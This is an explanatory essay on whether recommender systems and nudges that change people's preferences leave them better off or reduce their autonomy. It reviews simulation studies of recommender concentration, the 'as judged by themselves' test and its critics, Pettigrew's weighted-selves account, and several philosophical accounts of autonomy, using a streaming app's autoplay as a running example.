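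*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to follow these effects for longer. The simulations started from real Amazon purchases and listening records from the music service Last.fm, and covered two further years. In each simulation, users chose a recommended item with a fixed probability, between 0 and 100 percent, and otherwise chose for themselves. The recommender retrained every month on the new choices. The researchers repeated this with eight types of recommender.

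They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which shows how unevenly someone divides their consumption. The coefficient is 0 for a listener who plays four artists ten times each, and 0.675 for one who plays a single artist 37 times and three others once each. The measure excludes artists the listener never plays, so someone who plays only two artists equally often also scores 0.

In the simulations, individual consumption became steadily more uneven over the two years, however often users followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the greater variety found in other studies is illusory. But consumption also narrowed for users who never followed recommendations, probably because of how the simulation generates independent choices. Of the items a user considers, 40 percent come from their own past favourites, 40 percent from what is popular overall, and only 20 percent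 are random items they have not tried.

A recommender's effect is the difference it makes at a given time. Measured this way, recommendations made individual consumption more even in the Last.fm data and had smaller, less consistent effects in the Amazon data. Everyone's consumption can narrow over time even if people who follow recommendations end up with more variety than people who don't.

The simulations give clearer evidence of concentration across the whole population. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for total sales rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. As users relied more on that recommender, sales of coffee, already the most popular product, rose 36 percent, while sales of some other products collapsed. Another recommender directed more purchases to niche products. On the Last.fm data, the changes in concentration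 were much smaller.

Simulation is useful because researchers can run the same population with different recommenders and follow it for years, which companies rarely allow outsiders to do with real users. It can show that concentration depends on the recommender's design and on the market, but not how real people would respond, because researchers have to specify those responses in advance.

These simulations also cannot show whether anyone's tastes narrowed. When simulated users choose for themselves, an item's appeal depends on its popularity, the user's past behaviour and chance. The simulations do not separately measure how much users enjoy the item. Real purchase records have a similar limitation.

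## If a nudge changes preferences, who judges whether it helped?

Suppose a canteen serves fruit as the default dessert for a year, and this leads a student to prefer fruit to cake. The nudge was a success judged by the student's new tastes, but judged by the old ones, it replaced a year of good desserts with worse ones. Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but this method gives two answers when the policy has changed those preferences.

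### The as-judged-by-themselves test

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein argue that a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". The designer picks the method, but the people being nudged decide whether the result is good. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) sorts nudges into three classes to show when this test works.

Some nudges help people act on a clear preference they already have. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Other nudges help people with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he quits when the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. If Luke and Ted welcome these nudges both before and after, the test gives a clear answer.

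The remaining class covers people who would be content with more than one outcome, or whose preference comes from the nudge itself. Mary's default health plan is Bronze, which is cheap but covers less and leaves her to pay more of her own bills. She prefers it. If her default were Gold, which costs more and covers more, she would prefer Gold. Both defaults pass the test, so the designer cannot use it to choose between them.

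The test still rules out some nudges. Sunstein describes Gretchen, who likes high-calorie lunches. Her employer puts salad and fruit at the front of the cafeteria, and she comes to like those too. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. But the test may be easy to pass, since people tend to like what they have chosen. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) suggests that cognitive dissonance might leave people equally satisfied whichever way a default steered them.

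Some cases that look like Mary's are simpler. Jonathan enjoys phoning friends while driving until vivid warnings make him stop, and afterwards he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Sunstein presents this as a changed preference. But Jonathan's reason is that phoning while driving is dangerous, so the warnings may have changed only his belief about the risk. If so, his earlier and later selves want the same things, and the later one is better informed.

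For cases like Mary's, Sunstein proposes investigating welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. Researchers could compare the medical bills, untreated illnesses and money worries of similar people on the two plans, but they would still have to decide how much peace of mind is worth in higher premiums. Looking at active choosers avoids that decision, but these people may be healthier than those who leave the default alone. Even if 80 percent of them pick Bronze, it may not suit Mary.

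Hausman thinks Sunstein retreats in this answer. Sunstein first calls people's own judgements the "lodestar", then says that the lodestar is welfare and that people's judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. On the second version, Mary's approval is only evidence that she is better off. Hausman thinks this version is right, but it means that someone other than Mary needs a view of what is good for her.

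### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test. One concerns people who admit to a self-control problem and want help with it. Sugden accepts that such people pass the test but thinks there are few of them. The other is based on "latent" preferences, which people would act on if they made no mistakes. Sugden calls this version straightforwardly paternalistic because the designer has to work out what those preferences are.

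Sunstein replies that many people admit to poor self-control. In a survey of about 200 online workers, 70 percent agreed that they had some issue with it. This is weak evidence because the question first told them that many people believe they have such an issue. People who admit to overeating are also not necessarily asking for help with a pension. Sunstein says that he and Thaler embrace a mild form of paternalism, and that the test is meant to constrain it.

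Defenders of *Nudge* could therefore accept the label and keep the test. The blog post *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises a reply from Sugden that is harder to answer. If people's preferences depend on the context in which they choose, those preferences cannot determine which context to give them. Mary prefers Bronze as a Bronze customer and Gold as a Gold customer, so anyone who appeals to her preference has already picked a plan. Sunstein more or less concedes this when he says her case requires some analysis of welfare. The objection has little force against Luke's reminders, because he already wanted to take his medicine when the first one arrived.

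### Choices that change the chooser

Mary had no view before the nudge, but a nudge that reverses a view someone already held is harder to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem for what Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person's values. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains it with a case called Happy Parent.

A person without children prefers to stay that way because it leaves more time for friends and volunteering and more money for causes they care about. They also know that if they adopted a child, they would probably love the child so much that they would prefer being a parent. The government nudges them to adopt, and they do. Afterwards, they say they are glad. Judged by what they say afterwards, the nudge helped, although it steered them towards something they did not want at the time, and they approve only because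 it changed their preference.

Pettigrew takes the test to refer to people's considered evaluation, free of errors in reasoning. This reading does not resolve the new parent's case, because the new parent is not making an error. Expecting to be glad of a choice is also not always a good reason to make it. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around age forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but she still ought to wait.

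An obvious fix is to ask people both before and after the nudge. That blocks the nudge in Happy Parent, since the person would have objected beforehand. Pettigrew shows that it fails in another case, Unhappy Parent, where the numbers represent how much the person values each life.

| When the person is asked | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
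| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

Parenthood scores higher in every row, so the person would approve of the nudge at both times. But after adopting, they value their life at 12, whereas without the nudge they would have valued it at 120, with slight regret about not having children. Asking twice doesn't reveal this loss because each answer only ranks the two lives by the person's preferences at that time.

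### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's solution comes from his theory of how to make such decisions for oneself. A person choosing today chooses on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as the head of a collective chooses on behalf of its members. For each possible life, they should find out how much each self within that life values it, multiply each value by a weight, and add up the results. Pettigrew calls a single self's valuation a local utility and the weighted sum a global utility.

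Suppose the present self values a child-free life at 10 and parenthood at 6. The later self would value parenthood at 12 after becoming a parent, and a child-free life at 10 after staying child-free. If *w* is the weight on the later self and 1 − *w* the weight on the present one, parenthood is worth

(1 − *w*) × 6 + *w* × 12 = 6 + 6*w*.

The child-free life is worth 10 whatever the weights, because both selves in that life value it at 10. With equal weights, parenthood is worth 9 and the person should stay child-free. With a weight of 0.75 on the later self, parenthood is worth 10.5 and the person should adopt. Parenthood becomes the better choice when *w*, the weight on the later self, exceeds two thirds.

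Under Pettigrew's final test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. Consider someone who always gives a weight of 0.75 to whichever self is making the judgement and 0.25 to the other. Before adopting, they value parenthood at 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 12 = 7.5, which is less than 10. Afterwards, they value it at 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 12 = 10.5, which is more than 10. The nudge fails the test because they would have objected beforehand, even though they approve afterwards.

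The test also gives the result Pettigrew wants in Unhappy Parent. With a weight of 0.75 on the present self, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 before the decision, compared with 120 for staying child-free.

The Happy Parent case is less reassuring. In Pettigrew's own version, the person values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and a child-free life scores 12, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge this person to adopt after all. Any weight above one thirtieth on the later self would give the same result, so a nudge that creates a strong enough attachment will pass this test almost regardless of what the person wants now.

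A recommender that adds up users' satisfaction at each moment has the same weakness, but Pettigrew's version has safeguards that the recommender lacks. The person sets the weights, and can give none to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. But they are still supposed to give some weight to a future self who is merely shallow and very easily pleased, and a weight of one thirtieth is small.

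### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew thinks people have some freedom in how much weight they give their different selves. They may have to give more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences. Beyond that, they can divide the weights equally or favour the selves they identify with most.

A government that wants to nudge people has to work out, from what they say and their past choices, how much weight they give to the preferences of the selves they might become. For example, someone who says they cannot recognise themselves in the parent they would become will probably give that parent's preferences little weight.

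The same difficulty affects ordinary nudges. Suppose a nudge would raise someone's pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. The extra £60 would do them more good in retirement than it does now, but they care so little about their retired self that they would rather spend it. If this lack of concern is a mistake in reasoning, the idealised test removes it and the nudge passes, but if it is a legitimate way to weigh their future against their present, the test should leave it in place. Pettigrew argues that designers should nearly always go by the person's own view of what is rational. An exception is someone who holds that view because of misleading evidence and would abandon it after hearing the arguments.

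Many people have never thought about how much weight to give their retired selves. For them, Pettigrew requires strong evidence that, if they did think about it, they would choose weights that favour the nudge, both before and after being nudged. Without this requirement, the government could shape its citizens' goals wherever they were undecided. The evidence would mostly be statistical, based on what similar people chose after thinking about it. Pettigrew admits that such knowledge is hard to get, so few nudges that change people's values could meet the standard in practice.

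Adding up values also assumes the selves use the same scale. Pettigrew treats the numbers as measuring how strongly a self values each life, but a point on one self's scale may still not equal a point on another's. Suppose parents give more generous ratings, so that a parent's 12 corresponds to 10 on the present self's scale. With a weight of 0.75 on the later self, parenthood is then worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10 = 9, and staying child-free again has the higher value.

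Researchers cannot easily infer the exchange rate from choices, because each self chooses by its own values. They would need an outside measure, such as mood, health or life satisfaction. With that measure, they could also compare how much Mary values Bronze when she has Bronze with how much she values Gold when she has Gold. But the judgment would then depend mostly on the measure, and Pettigrew's method would be close to Sunstein's direct inquiry into welfare.

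### Agentic and true preferences

Another approach is to look for a deeper preference that the nudge does not change. In *What I Really, Really Want*, the philosophers Engelen and Ivanković defend the idea that some preferences are truer than others. True preferences are more stable and fundamental than passing impulses, and they express who a person is or hopes to become. Someone who wants to be healthier but never goes for a run is failing to satisfy a true preference. They argue that without this idea, it is hard to make sense of people failing to live the life they want.

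They cite surveys, and statistics on what contributes to a healthy and financially stable life, in response to the objection that governments cannot know people's true preferences. They also note that a nudge lets people choose differently if its designer has guessed wrong. This safeguard works for people who still want something else, but it does little for Mary, who will be content with whatever plan she gets.

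Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, use the term "agentic" for the stable preferences people arrive at after many rounds of choosing, noticing how it feels and adjusting. These preferences rarely disappoint the people who hold them. As an example of how one might form, someone who hopes to become an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. They keep skipping the gym without minding, but they love the course, so they give up on space flight and look for a research job.

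They list seven signs of an agentic preference:

- The person has learned it through choice, feedback and reflection.
- It serves some higher goal.
- It fits with their other preferences into a coherent identity.
- Satisfying it feels about as good as they expected.
- They act on it repeatedly.
- They act on it without much deliberation.
- They need little willpower to act on it.

A designer does not have to find all seven, but should be wary of nudging if very few are present.

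Fabian and Dold reject approval after the fact as a justification for nudging. Customers may be as satisfied with smaller plates in a cafeteria as they were with large ones, but this does not show that the large plates had biased their choices. The small plates might introduce their own bias by suggesting how much it is normal to eat. Designers should therefore establish what people prefer and what bias affects their choices before nudging them.

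Fabian and Dold suggest an experiment to test whether sweets near the till keep people from eating as they want to. If so, people can be expected to choose healthy food when there are no sweets there, buy sweets and feel bad about it when there are, and return to healthy food when a nudge counteracts the temptation. Designers could also ask for consent in advance. For example, a university could test whether large plates interfere with what a representative sample of students wants, publish the results, and let all students vote on a redesign.

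Asking first is an improvement, but the seven signs are less reliable when a nudge has been running for years. Someone who has watched autoplayed clips every night since school shows four of them: they watch repeatedly, without deliberation, without willpower, and with about as much enjoyment as they expect. This is true whether they discovered the taste themselves or the app trained it. Fabian and Dold hold that nudges affect people's choices but not the agentic preferences underneath. This is plausible for one lunch but much less so for a year of fruit by default, because agentic preferences form through repeated choices and feedback, which the year provides.

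The account is also of little help when people make a choice for the first time. Fabian and Dold say that school-leavers choosing a degree are unlikely to have an agentic preference, since they have had few chances to learn from similar choices. The same is true of most people deciding whether to become parents.

### The case against purified preferences

Hausman doubts that people always have a deeper preference to find, though some mistakes are easy to identify by a person's own standards. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Correcting that false belief is enough to show what she wanted, because she would not have drunk the wine if she had known.

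Hausman describes a friend close to diabetes who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse, knowing about the sugar and the risk, and regrets it the next morning. An economist who calls the second helping a mistake has to treat the morning's preference as the real one and the evening's as a distortion. Economists call this correction "preference purification". Hausman objects that the friend could equally be a lover of good food whose regret comes from a strict upbringing, in which case the morning's preference would be the distortion. If people construct many of their preferences while choosing, the economist may be inventing a preference ranking instead of discovering one the friend already had.

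Costella (2020) goes further in *Behavioral Economics*, arguing that if all preferences are constructed, everyone is in Mary's position rather than Luke's or Ted's. She adds that even if stable preferences exist, it is hard to separate them from the way a choice is presented. Her example, from Sugden and two colleagues, is SuperReasoner, who has unlimited information and never makes an error. SuperReasoner might still take a Mars bar when it is next to the till and a healthy snack when that is there instead. This is inconsistent only if the position of the food is mere presentation and not part of what SuperReasoner wants. It seems obvious that position is mere presentation in a cafeteria, but with a retirement plan it is less clear where the presentation ends, and the economist may end up deciding for the chooser.

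Costella's point about presentation is sound, but it does not show that everyone is like Mary. Costella acknowledges that constructed preferences may still be stable. Hausman mentions a longtime vegetarian who will not suddenly order steak, though she may make up her ranking of unfamiliar vegetable dishes on the spot. People who already planned to spend their tax refunds also ignored a default that would have saved the money. True preferences are therefore a usable standard for Luke and probably for Ted, but not for Mary, because the nudge formed the only preference she has.

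### Rules of thumb

Hausman would drop the as-judged-by-themselves test and rely on generalisations about what is good for most people. A designer could then justify putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria without knowing what any particular customer truly prefers. The justification needs only three generalisations: fruit is healthier than mousse, better health is good for people, and mousse has no other generally important benefit.

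This standard has the advantage of not changing when preferences do. For the student who learned to like fruit, fruit was the healthier choice both before and after the change. But Hausman's last premise is doubtful, because people eat mousse for pleasure and disagree about how much pleasure is worth giving up for health. There is also no comparable rule of thumb for choosing between Bronze and Gold, or for deciding whether to have children.

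Hausman thinks such generalisations would be a questionable basis for coercion but can justify nudges, because nudges are weak and anyone who wants the mousse can still have it. Like Engelen and Ivanković's safeguard, this defence is weaker if the nudge changes what people want. If a nudge has made a customer lose the taste for mousse, the freedom to take it no longer corrects the designer's mistakes.

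### When the intervention is large

Some policies aim to change preferences. Kniess (2024), in *Shaping people's preferences*, notes that modern tobacco control often seeks to cultivate a preference for a healthy lifestyle. Environmental policies can also change preferences, intentionally or not, and on a much larger scale than a cafeteria nudge.

Suppose a city replaces most of its car lanes with tram lines. Beforehand, the average resident would pay €200 a year to keep the car lanes. Ten years later, the average resident would pay €400 a year to keep the trams. A cost-benefit analysis based on the earlier preferences shows a loss of €200 per person per year, while one based on the later preferences shows a gain of €400. The endowment effect may explain part of the difference, since both times people were valuing something they already had. The rest could come from better information about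 trams or a real change in how people want to live.

A small nudge leaves most of a person's preferences unchanged, and these can help us judge the few that change. The student who switched from cake to fruit still wants to be healthy, save money and enjoy lunch. The trams may change where people live, work and shop and how they spend their free time, which would leave fewer unchanged preferences to judge by.

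The other methods have problems too. Informed, active choosers in the new city have also spent ten years getting used to trams, so the trams will have shaped their agentic preferences. An advance vote leaves out children and people who have yet to move there. Pettigrew's sum combines the selves of one person, and it is unclear how it should treat a population whose members change. Hausman's generalisations work better, because cleaner air and fewer road injuries are good for people whether or not they like trams. But the city also has to weigh those benefits against the convenience of driving, which residents may value differently once the trams are running.

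## When does influence over preferences undermine autonomy?

An influence can leave people better off and still reduce their control over what they come to want. Philosophers call this a loss of autonomy, where autonomy means governing one's own choices and values. They disagree about what autonomy requires, and this matters most when an influence changes a preference, because people may then happily act on a preference they did little to form.

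Suppose Nina likes documentaries. Whenever a programme ends, her streaming app starts another, and it increasingly picks reality shows because they keep people like her watching. She rarely stops them. A year later she prefers reality shows, chooses them herself, and says she is content.

Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* lists coercion, removing options and deception among the clearest ways to violate someone's autonomy. The app did none of these to Nina. She could have searched for a documentary on any evening, and nobody lied to her. If she has lost some autonomy, we need another explanation.

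### Does she endorse the preference?

On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own if they want to have it. A smoker's craving is therefore not their own if they wish it would go away.

On this account, Nina's preference is autonomous if she is glad to be someone who likes reality shows, however she came to like them, but not if she wishes she still wanted documentaries. We can't infer which is true from her contentment, because people can enjoy something and wish they didn't.

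However, meta-preferences can change along with the preferences they are about. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that someone who adopts a child may also come to prefer having a parent's preferences. Similarly, a year of reality shows may have changed Nina's idea of a good evening. Her endorsement would then be another effect of the app, and so poor evidence that the preference is her own.

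On John Christman's account, autonomy depends instead on the preference's history. As Parmer summarises it, a motivation is a person's own if they did not resist its formation, or would not have resisted it on rational reflection. To apply this, we would tell Nina how the app picked her programmes and ask whether she objects. If she does, the preference is not autonomous, even if she still enjoys the programmes.

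Whether people think a nudge undermines their autonomy may depend on how it is explained to them. Wachner, Adriaanse and de Ridder found in *And How Would That Make You Feel?* that people expected a default nudge to violate their autonomy, but not a nudge based on social norms. In a further study with 750 participants, the researchers left out the explanation that most people are unaware of such influences, and the nudges had a less negative effect on expected autonomy.

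Nina may also approve of the process only because she likes the result, like the parent who was glad to have been nudged into adopting. Pettigrew thinks such a parent could still be glad after learning that the government had used subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. Christman's test needs a safeguard against this, such as asking Nina whether she would accept the same process if it were now moving her from reality shows to televised poker, which she has no wish to enjoy. If she would object, her approval probably comes from her new taste and not from her view of the process.

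### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available. Bovens distinguishes two readings of the fable. The fox may convince himself that the grapes are unripe, which changes his belief, or he may stop wanting them, as in Elster's version, which changes his preference. Similarly, Nina may think the app has run out of good documentaries, or she may have lost her taste for them.

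According to Bovens, Elster objects that the fox did not form his new preference autonomously. The same objection applies to Nina if she stopped wanting documentaries because they had dropped out of sight, but not if she watched both kinds of programme and discovered that she liked reality shows more. Her case is also milder than the fox's, because she could find the documentaries with a short search.

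Bovens thinks the fox's real problem is incoherence. The fox still likes juicy summer fruit, so his indifference to these grapes does not fit his other preferences. His indifference may not last either. If someone lowered the vine, he might soon be eating grapes again. We could test Nina's preference for reality shows in the same way, by finding out whether she still buys history books and visits museums, then putting documentaries back on her home screen for a few months. If her other interests are unchanged and she returns to documentaries, her preference for reality shows was never very firm.

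Bovens counts a new preference as genuine if the person's tastes have changed throughout and the change lasts, and he sees no general problem in her having acquired it without autonomy. But he is "slightly nervous" about nudges that push people towards something they did not think was in their interest. He has good reason to be, because more thorough influence more easily meets his conditions for a genuine preference. An app that changed only what Nina watches would leave her preferences in conflict, while one that also ended her interest in history would make them coherent again. Coherence and durability are therefore better evidence that a preference has changed than that the person controlled the change.

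### Reasoning well while nudged

Parmer begins with single decisions. On this account, autonomy partly consists of self-guidance, which requires reasoning well, and people can reason well with simple rules. For example, when an option's many features tend to go together, counting its good and bad points can predict its quality better than a statistical regression. Such a rule must suit the situation, and people must be able to depart from it when they see a reason to.

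Parmer sets three conditions for a responsible nudge. It should rely on a rule that is good to reason with in the situation. Using the rule should involve the person's own view of what matters. And seeing a better reason to do something else should be able to interrupt the nudge's effect.

On a typical evening, Nina seems to meet all three conditions. She keeps watching if the next show is good enough, which is a sensible rule when she is tired. She judges for herself what counts as good enough, and she turns the app off if she has to get up early. She is still guiding herself, provided that she really can stop autoplay when she has reason to. Parmer knew of no study that had tested this directly.

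But Parmer also describes a grocer who puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks at the same price by the till. Shoppers take the first snack that is good enough. They reason well, and the grocer relies on this to sell them worse food. Parmer calls this manipulation and concludes that it must undermine some part of autonomy other than self-guidance. If Nina's app picks reality shows because they earn more, it works the same way.

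A year of autoplay creates a further problem for the third condition. Nina is supposed to be able to interrupt the app based on her own view of what is worth watching, but that view has gradually changed. Autoplay could meet Parmer's conditions every evening and still, over the year, remove her reasons to stop.

### Autonomy and knowledge

Enoch's account helps explain what is missing by separating sovereignty, which is having the final say over what one does, from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to a dessert has sovereignty but acts against a deep commitment. If the dieter's son takes the dessert away, the meal fits the dieter's commitments, but the dieter no longer has the final say.

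In Enoch's main example, a diner keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting, and the cafeteria's owner places the bacon away from eye level. The diner doesn't take any. The nudge seems to take something away from the diner's autonomy, even though the choice was the diner's to make and fits the diner's commitments.

Enoch explains this by comparing autonomy to knowledge. If a skilled archer hits the bullseye by a fluke, the hit is not a full achievement, because skill does not explain it. Many philosophers say something similar about knowledge. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time, because knowledge requires reaching the truth because one reasoned well. Likewise, full autonomy requires that a person's choice fit their commitments because they were in control. The diner's choice does not meet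 this requirement, since the owner is part of the explanation for why the diner took no bacon.

Autonomy comes in degrees on this account. The more a nudge explains a person's choice, the more it reduces their autonomy, so a default that almost everyone keeps reduces autonomy more than one that many people reject. Enoch accepts that every effective nudge reduces autonomy somewhat, even one that people set up for themselves. Whether a nudge is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other. For example, someone who waits until their partner has had a good dinner to bring up holidays may owe the partner a more open discussion.

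This account assumes that a person's commitments stay the same. Enoch notes that deep commitments can also shift, and that only some of these shifts involve a loss of autonomy, but sets the question aside. The comparison still suggests an answer for Nina. Suppose she used to care about learning from what she watched. In the first months, she had the final say, but her viewing did not fit her commitments. After a year it does fit, but this does not show that she is autonomous, because the app has changed her commitments to match her viewing.

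### When there was no settled preference

So far Nina has started with a clear preference for documentaries. In *Nudges and hard choices*, Raskoff (2022) considers people who have no overall preference between two options because they have not settled how to weigh their values. This differs from indifference. Someone exactly indifferent between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher should choose medicine if its salary rises by 1 percent, but many people who are torn between the two careers would still be torn after the raise.

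Raskoff distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Decisional autonomy is choosing what one already prefers, and a nudge can help with that. Formative autonomy is settling what one prefers by deciding how much each value should count. When a nudge leads people to an option before they have weighed their values, it may settle their preference for them.

Suppose Nina valued documentaries for what she learned and reality shows for relaxation, and had never decided how much relaxation was worth. Raskoff's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* describes two ways a nudge could affect someone in her position. She might drift, watching reality shows without ever settling whether she prefers them. Or she might adapt, and come to prefer them because they are what she has been watching. Raskoff thinks adapting arguably undermines her autonomy more, even though it leaves her content with what she watches, because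 an outside influence has then settled a preference she could have settled herself.

The stakes also matter. Raskoff is mainly concerned with decisions such as whether to continue chemotherapy or enter a hospice, and sees little problem with a restaurant menu that nudges someone towards oatmeal instead of pancakes. One evening of television is a similarly minor choice. But Nina's two hours a night add up to 730 hours a year, and she might have thought harder about that total if she had faced it as one decision.

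If nudges work best on people without clear preferences, as Venema and colleagues proposed, they will often have the most influence where formative autonomy is at stake. Exercising this autonomy is harder to define, and Raskoff leaves open how people can rationally settle a preference that their values do not determine. Still, we can ask whether Nina ever compared the two ways of spending her evenings and had a real chance to choose between them.

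### Agency over time

Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, argues that nudges rarely threaten autonomy and that the greater danger is to agency, the ability to shape oneself over time by making choices. Schubert uses the philosopher Sarah Buss's undemanding account of autonomy, in which people act autonomously unless their motives come from something that prevents them from functioning minimally well, such as mania or a self-destructive compulsion. How they acquired their character doesn't matter. On this account, Nina is autonomous unless her viewing has become compulsive.

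Agency is more demanding. Schubert draws on Christine Korsgaard, who holds that people make themselves into someone in particular by acting on principles they identify with. Korsgaard's counterexample is Jeremy, a student who follows one impulse after another and never forms a settled will. Schubert worries that too much convenience could make people more like Jeremy. If software keeps choosing for them, they may get out of practice at choosing and rely on it even more.

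Unlike the other accounts, this one applies even if Nina's preference has not changed. An app that knew her deepest commitments and always picked a suitable documentary could still weaken her agency. But people need help with some choices so that they have time and attention for others. Schubert therefore looks for a balance and is less worried about nudges towards basic retirement saving, which can protect people from hardship that would limit their later choices.

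Whether autoplay has harmed Nina's agency depends on the rest of her life. If she uses the effort she saves to run a choir, she may have lost nothing important. Schubert's case rests on argument, not measurements of how nudges affect people over time. Bovens similarly worries that nudges could make people less able to take responsibility for themselves, and explains why comparing countries would not settle the question. If people in countries with more paternalist policies took less responsibility, the policies might be the cause or the result. An experiment could turn autoplay off for a random half of an app's users for a year, then ask everyone to choose programmes from the same unranked list. If those who had kept autoplay gave up more often, that would support the worry.

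### Every preference has causes

Defenders of nudging can reply that these accounts are too demanding. Nina's taste for documentaries also had outside causes, perhaps a parent who watched them or an earlier version of the app that promoted them. If outside causes were enough to undermine autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

An app cannot present options neutrally. When a programme ends, the app has to start another, show a menu or stop, and a menu has to put something first. Schubert notes that critics of government nudges often overlook that private companies already steer people's choices.

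This is a good argument against requiring preferences to be free of influence, but it does not justify every influence. The app had to do something when a programme ended, but it did not have to pick whatever would keep Nina watching. Schubert also distinguishes unavoidable choice architecture from deliberate steering, and adds that designers can often ask people to choose for themselves.

Enoch's account concerns what best explains a choice, so it does not need a neutral baseline. Suppose two cafeterias keep the bacon in the same low place, one to help diners resist it and the other for no particular reason. The owner's purpose usually belongs in the best explanation of diners' choices in the first cafeteria, but not in the second. A company's decision to maximise viewing time could likewise be part of the best explanation of Nina's choices, even if nobody there meant to change her taste.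 The account's weakness is that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on who is asking and what they take for granted.

Another defence is that many influences improve people's reasoning. If someone tells the diner that a dish contains bacon, the diner's choice changes, but Enoch sees no loss of autonomy because the diner can reason with the information. Sunstein also argues that nudges free people's attention for decisions that matter more to them. Engelen and Nys (2019) reply in *Nudging and Autonomy* that freeing attention supports autonomy only indirectly, and that many nudges concern important decisions such as pensions.

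In defending nudging, Engelen and Nys distinguish autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals, from "autocracy", the ability to achieve them. A reminder to stop watching at eleven helps Nina achieve a goal she already has, whereas autoplay may influence which goals she sets. Engelen and Nys argue that autonomy has "perimeters", within which people's preferences and decisions can change without undermining it, and that most nudges keep people inside them. A move from documentaries to reality shows seems a modest change. The change would be larger if Nina also gave up her friends or her ambition to make films. The idea of perimeters sensibly avoids treating every small influence as a threat, but someone still has to determine where Nina's lie.

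### Is transparency enough?

If influence is unavoidable, perhaps people at least need to be able to see it. Bovens discusses a government that tries to reduce obesity by inserting subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Announcing the policy would not make it acceptable, because viewers still could not tell when they were seeing a picture. Besides openness about the type of influence, Bovens therefore requires that a watchful person be able, in principle, to recognise each instance and its purpose. A cafeteria can meet this condition without a sign, since anyone can see where the fruit is.

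Autoplay only partly meets this requirement. Nina can see the next show starting, but not why the app picked it or what it would have offered someone else. To recognise how the app was steering her, she would need an explanation of its selections or an unpersonalised list to compare them with.

Transparency would make it easier for her to resist, and if she then deliberately kept using the app, that decision would help explain what she watches. Enoch thinks this is why transparent nudges typically undermine autonomy less than hidden ones. But an explanation after a year would not return her to the position she was in before her preference changed, because she would already like reality shows.

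### What would each account need to know?

The objection that every preference has causes does not defeat most of these accounts, because they do not require uncaused preferences. Frankfurt's account avoids the objection by ignoring causes altogether, so it cannot rule out an influence that produces both a preference and the person's endorsement of it. Elster's account is the most vulnerable, since nearly all tastes depend partly on what people have come across. It needs a way to separate adaptation from ordinary discovery.

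Schubert also objects that people know too little about their own motives for some of these tests to work, that philosophers disagree about which reasons are good ones, and that coherence is no guide when preferences are incomplete. These objections limit what we can conclude about Nina, but they do not make the tests useless. She can judge a process that someone has described to her without complete self-knowledge, and we do not need a full theory of rationality to see that a show starting automatically is a weak reason to value it.

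| Account | What we would need to know about Nina | How we might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants to have her new preference | Ask what she would like to enjoy watching |
| Christman | Whether she would reject the process | Explain it accurately, then ask about the same process with an unwelcome result |
| Elster | Whether she gave up documentaries because they were hard to find | Compare her with similar viewers who kept seeing both kinds of programme |
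| Parmer | Whether her own reasons could stop autoplay | See whether she turns it off when she has other plans |
| Enoch | Whether her control explains why her viewing fits her commitments | Compare her commitments before and after, and with those of viewers without autoplay |
| Raskoff | Whether she had settled her preference beforehand | Offer slightly better versions of each option and see whether they decide the matter |
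| Schubert | Whether she can still make and carry out her own choices | Observe her choices without recommendations, including choices outside the app |

Christman's and Enoch's accounts are the most useful for the original case, in which Nina had a clear preference and the app changed it. Christman's allows her to accept the influence, and Enoch's explains why her later satisfaction is not enough. If she had no settled preference at the start, Raskoff's account fits better.

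### Which Nina?

All the accounts that rely on Nina's judgement need to specify when she is asked for it. Pettigrew points out that if people only have to endorse a preference while they have it, some addicts will count as autonomous. If they have to endorse it beforehand, many parents will not count as autonomous, because they did not endorse a parent's preferences before they had children.

It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to the self that exists at a particular time. Suppose Nina had foreseen the change and asked the app to block reality shows for a year. The block would have protected her earlier preference but removed an option her later self might want. If each self has its own claim to autonomy, the block reduces the later self's autonomy, but if autonomy belongs to the whole person, the block may be a good example of Nina directing her own life. Pettigrew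 sets out the problem without proposing a solution.

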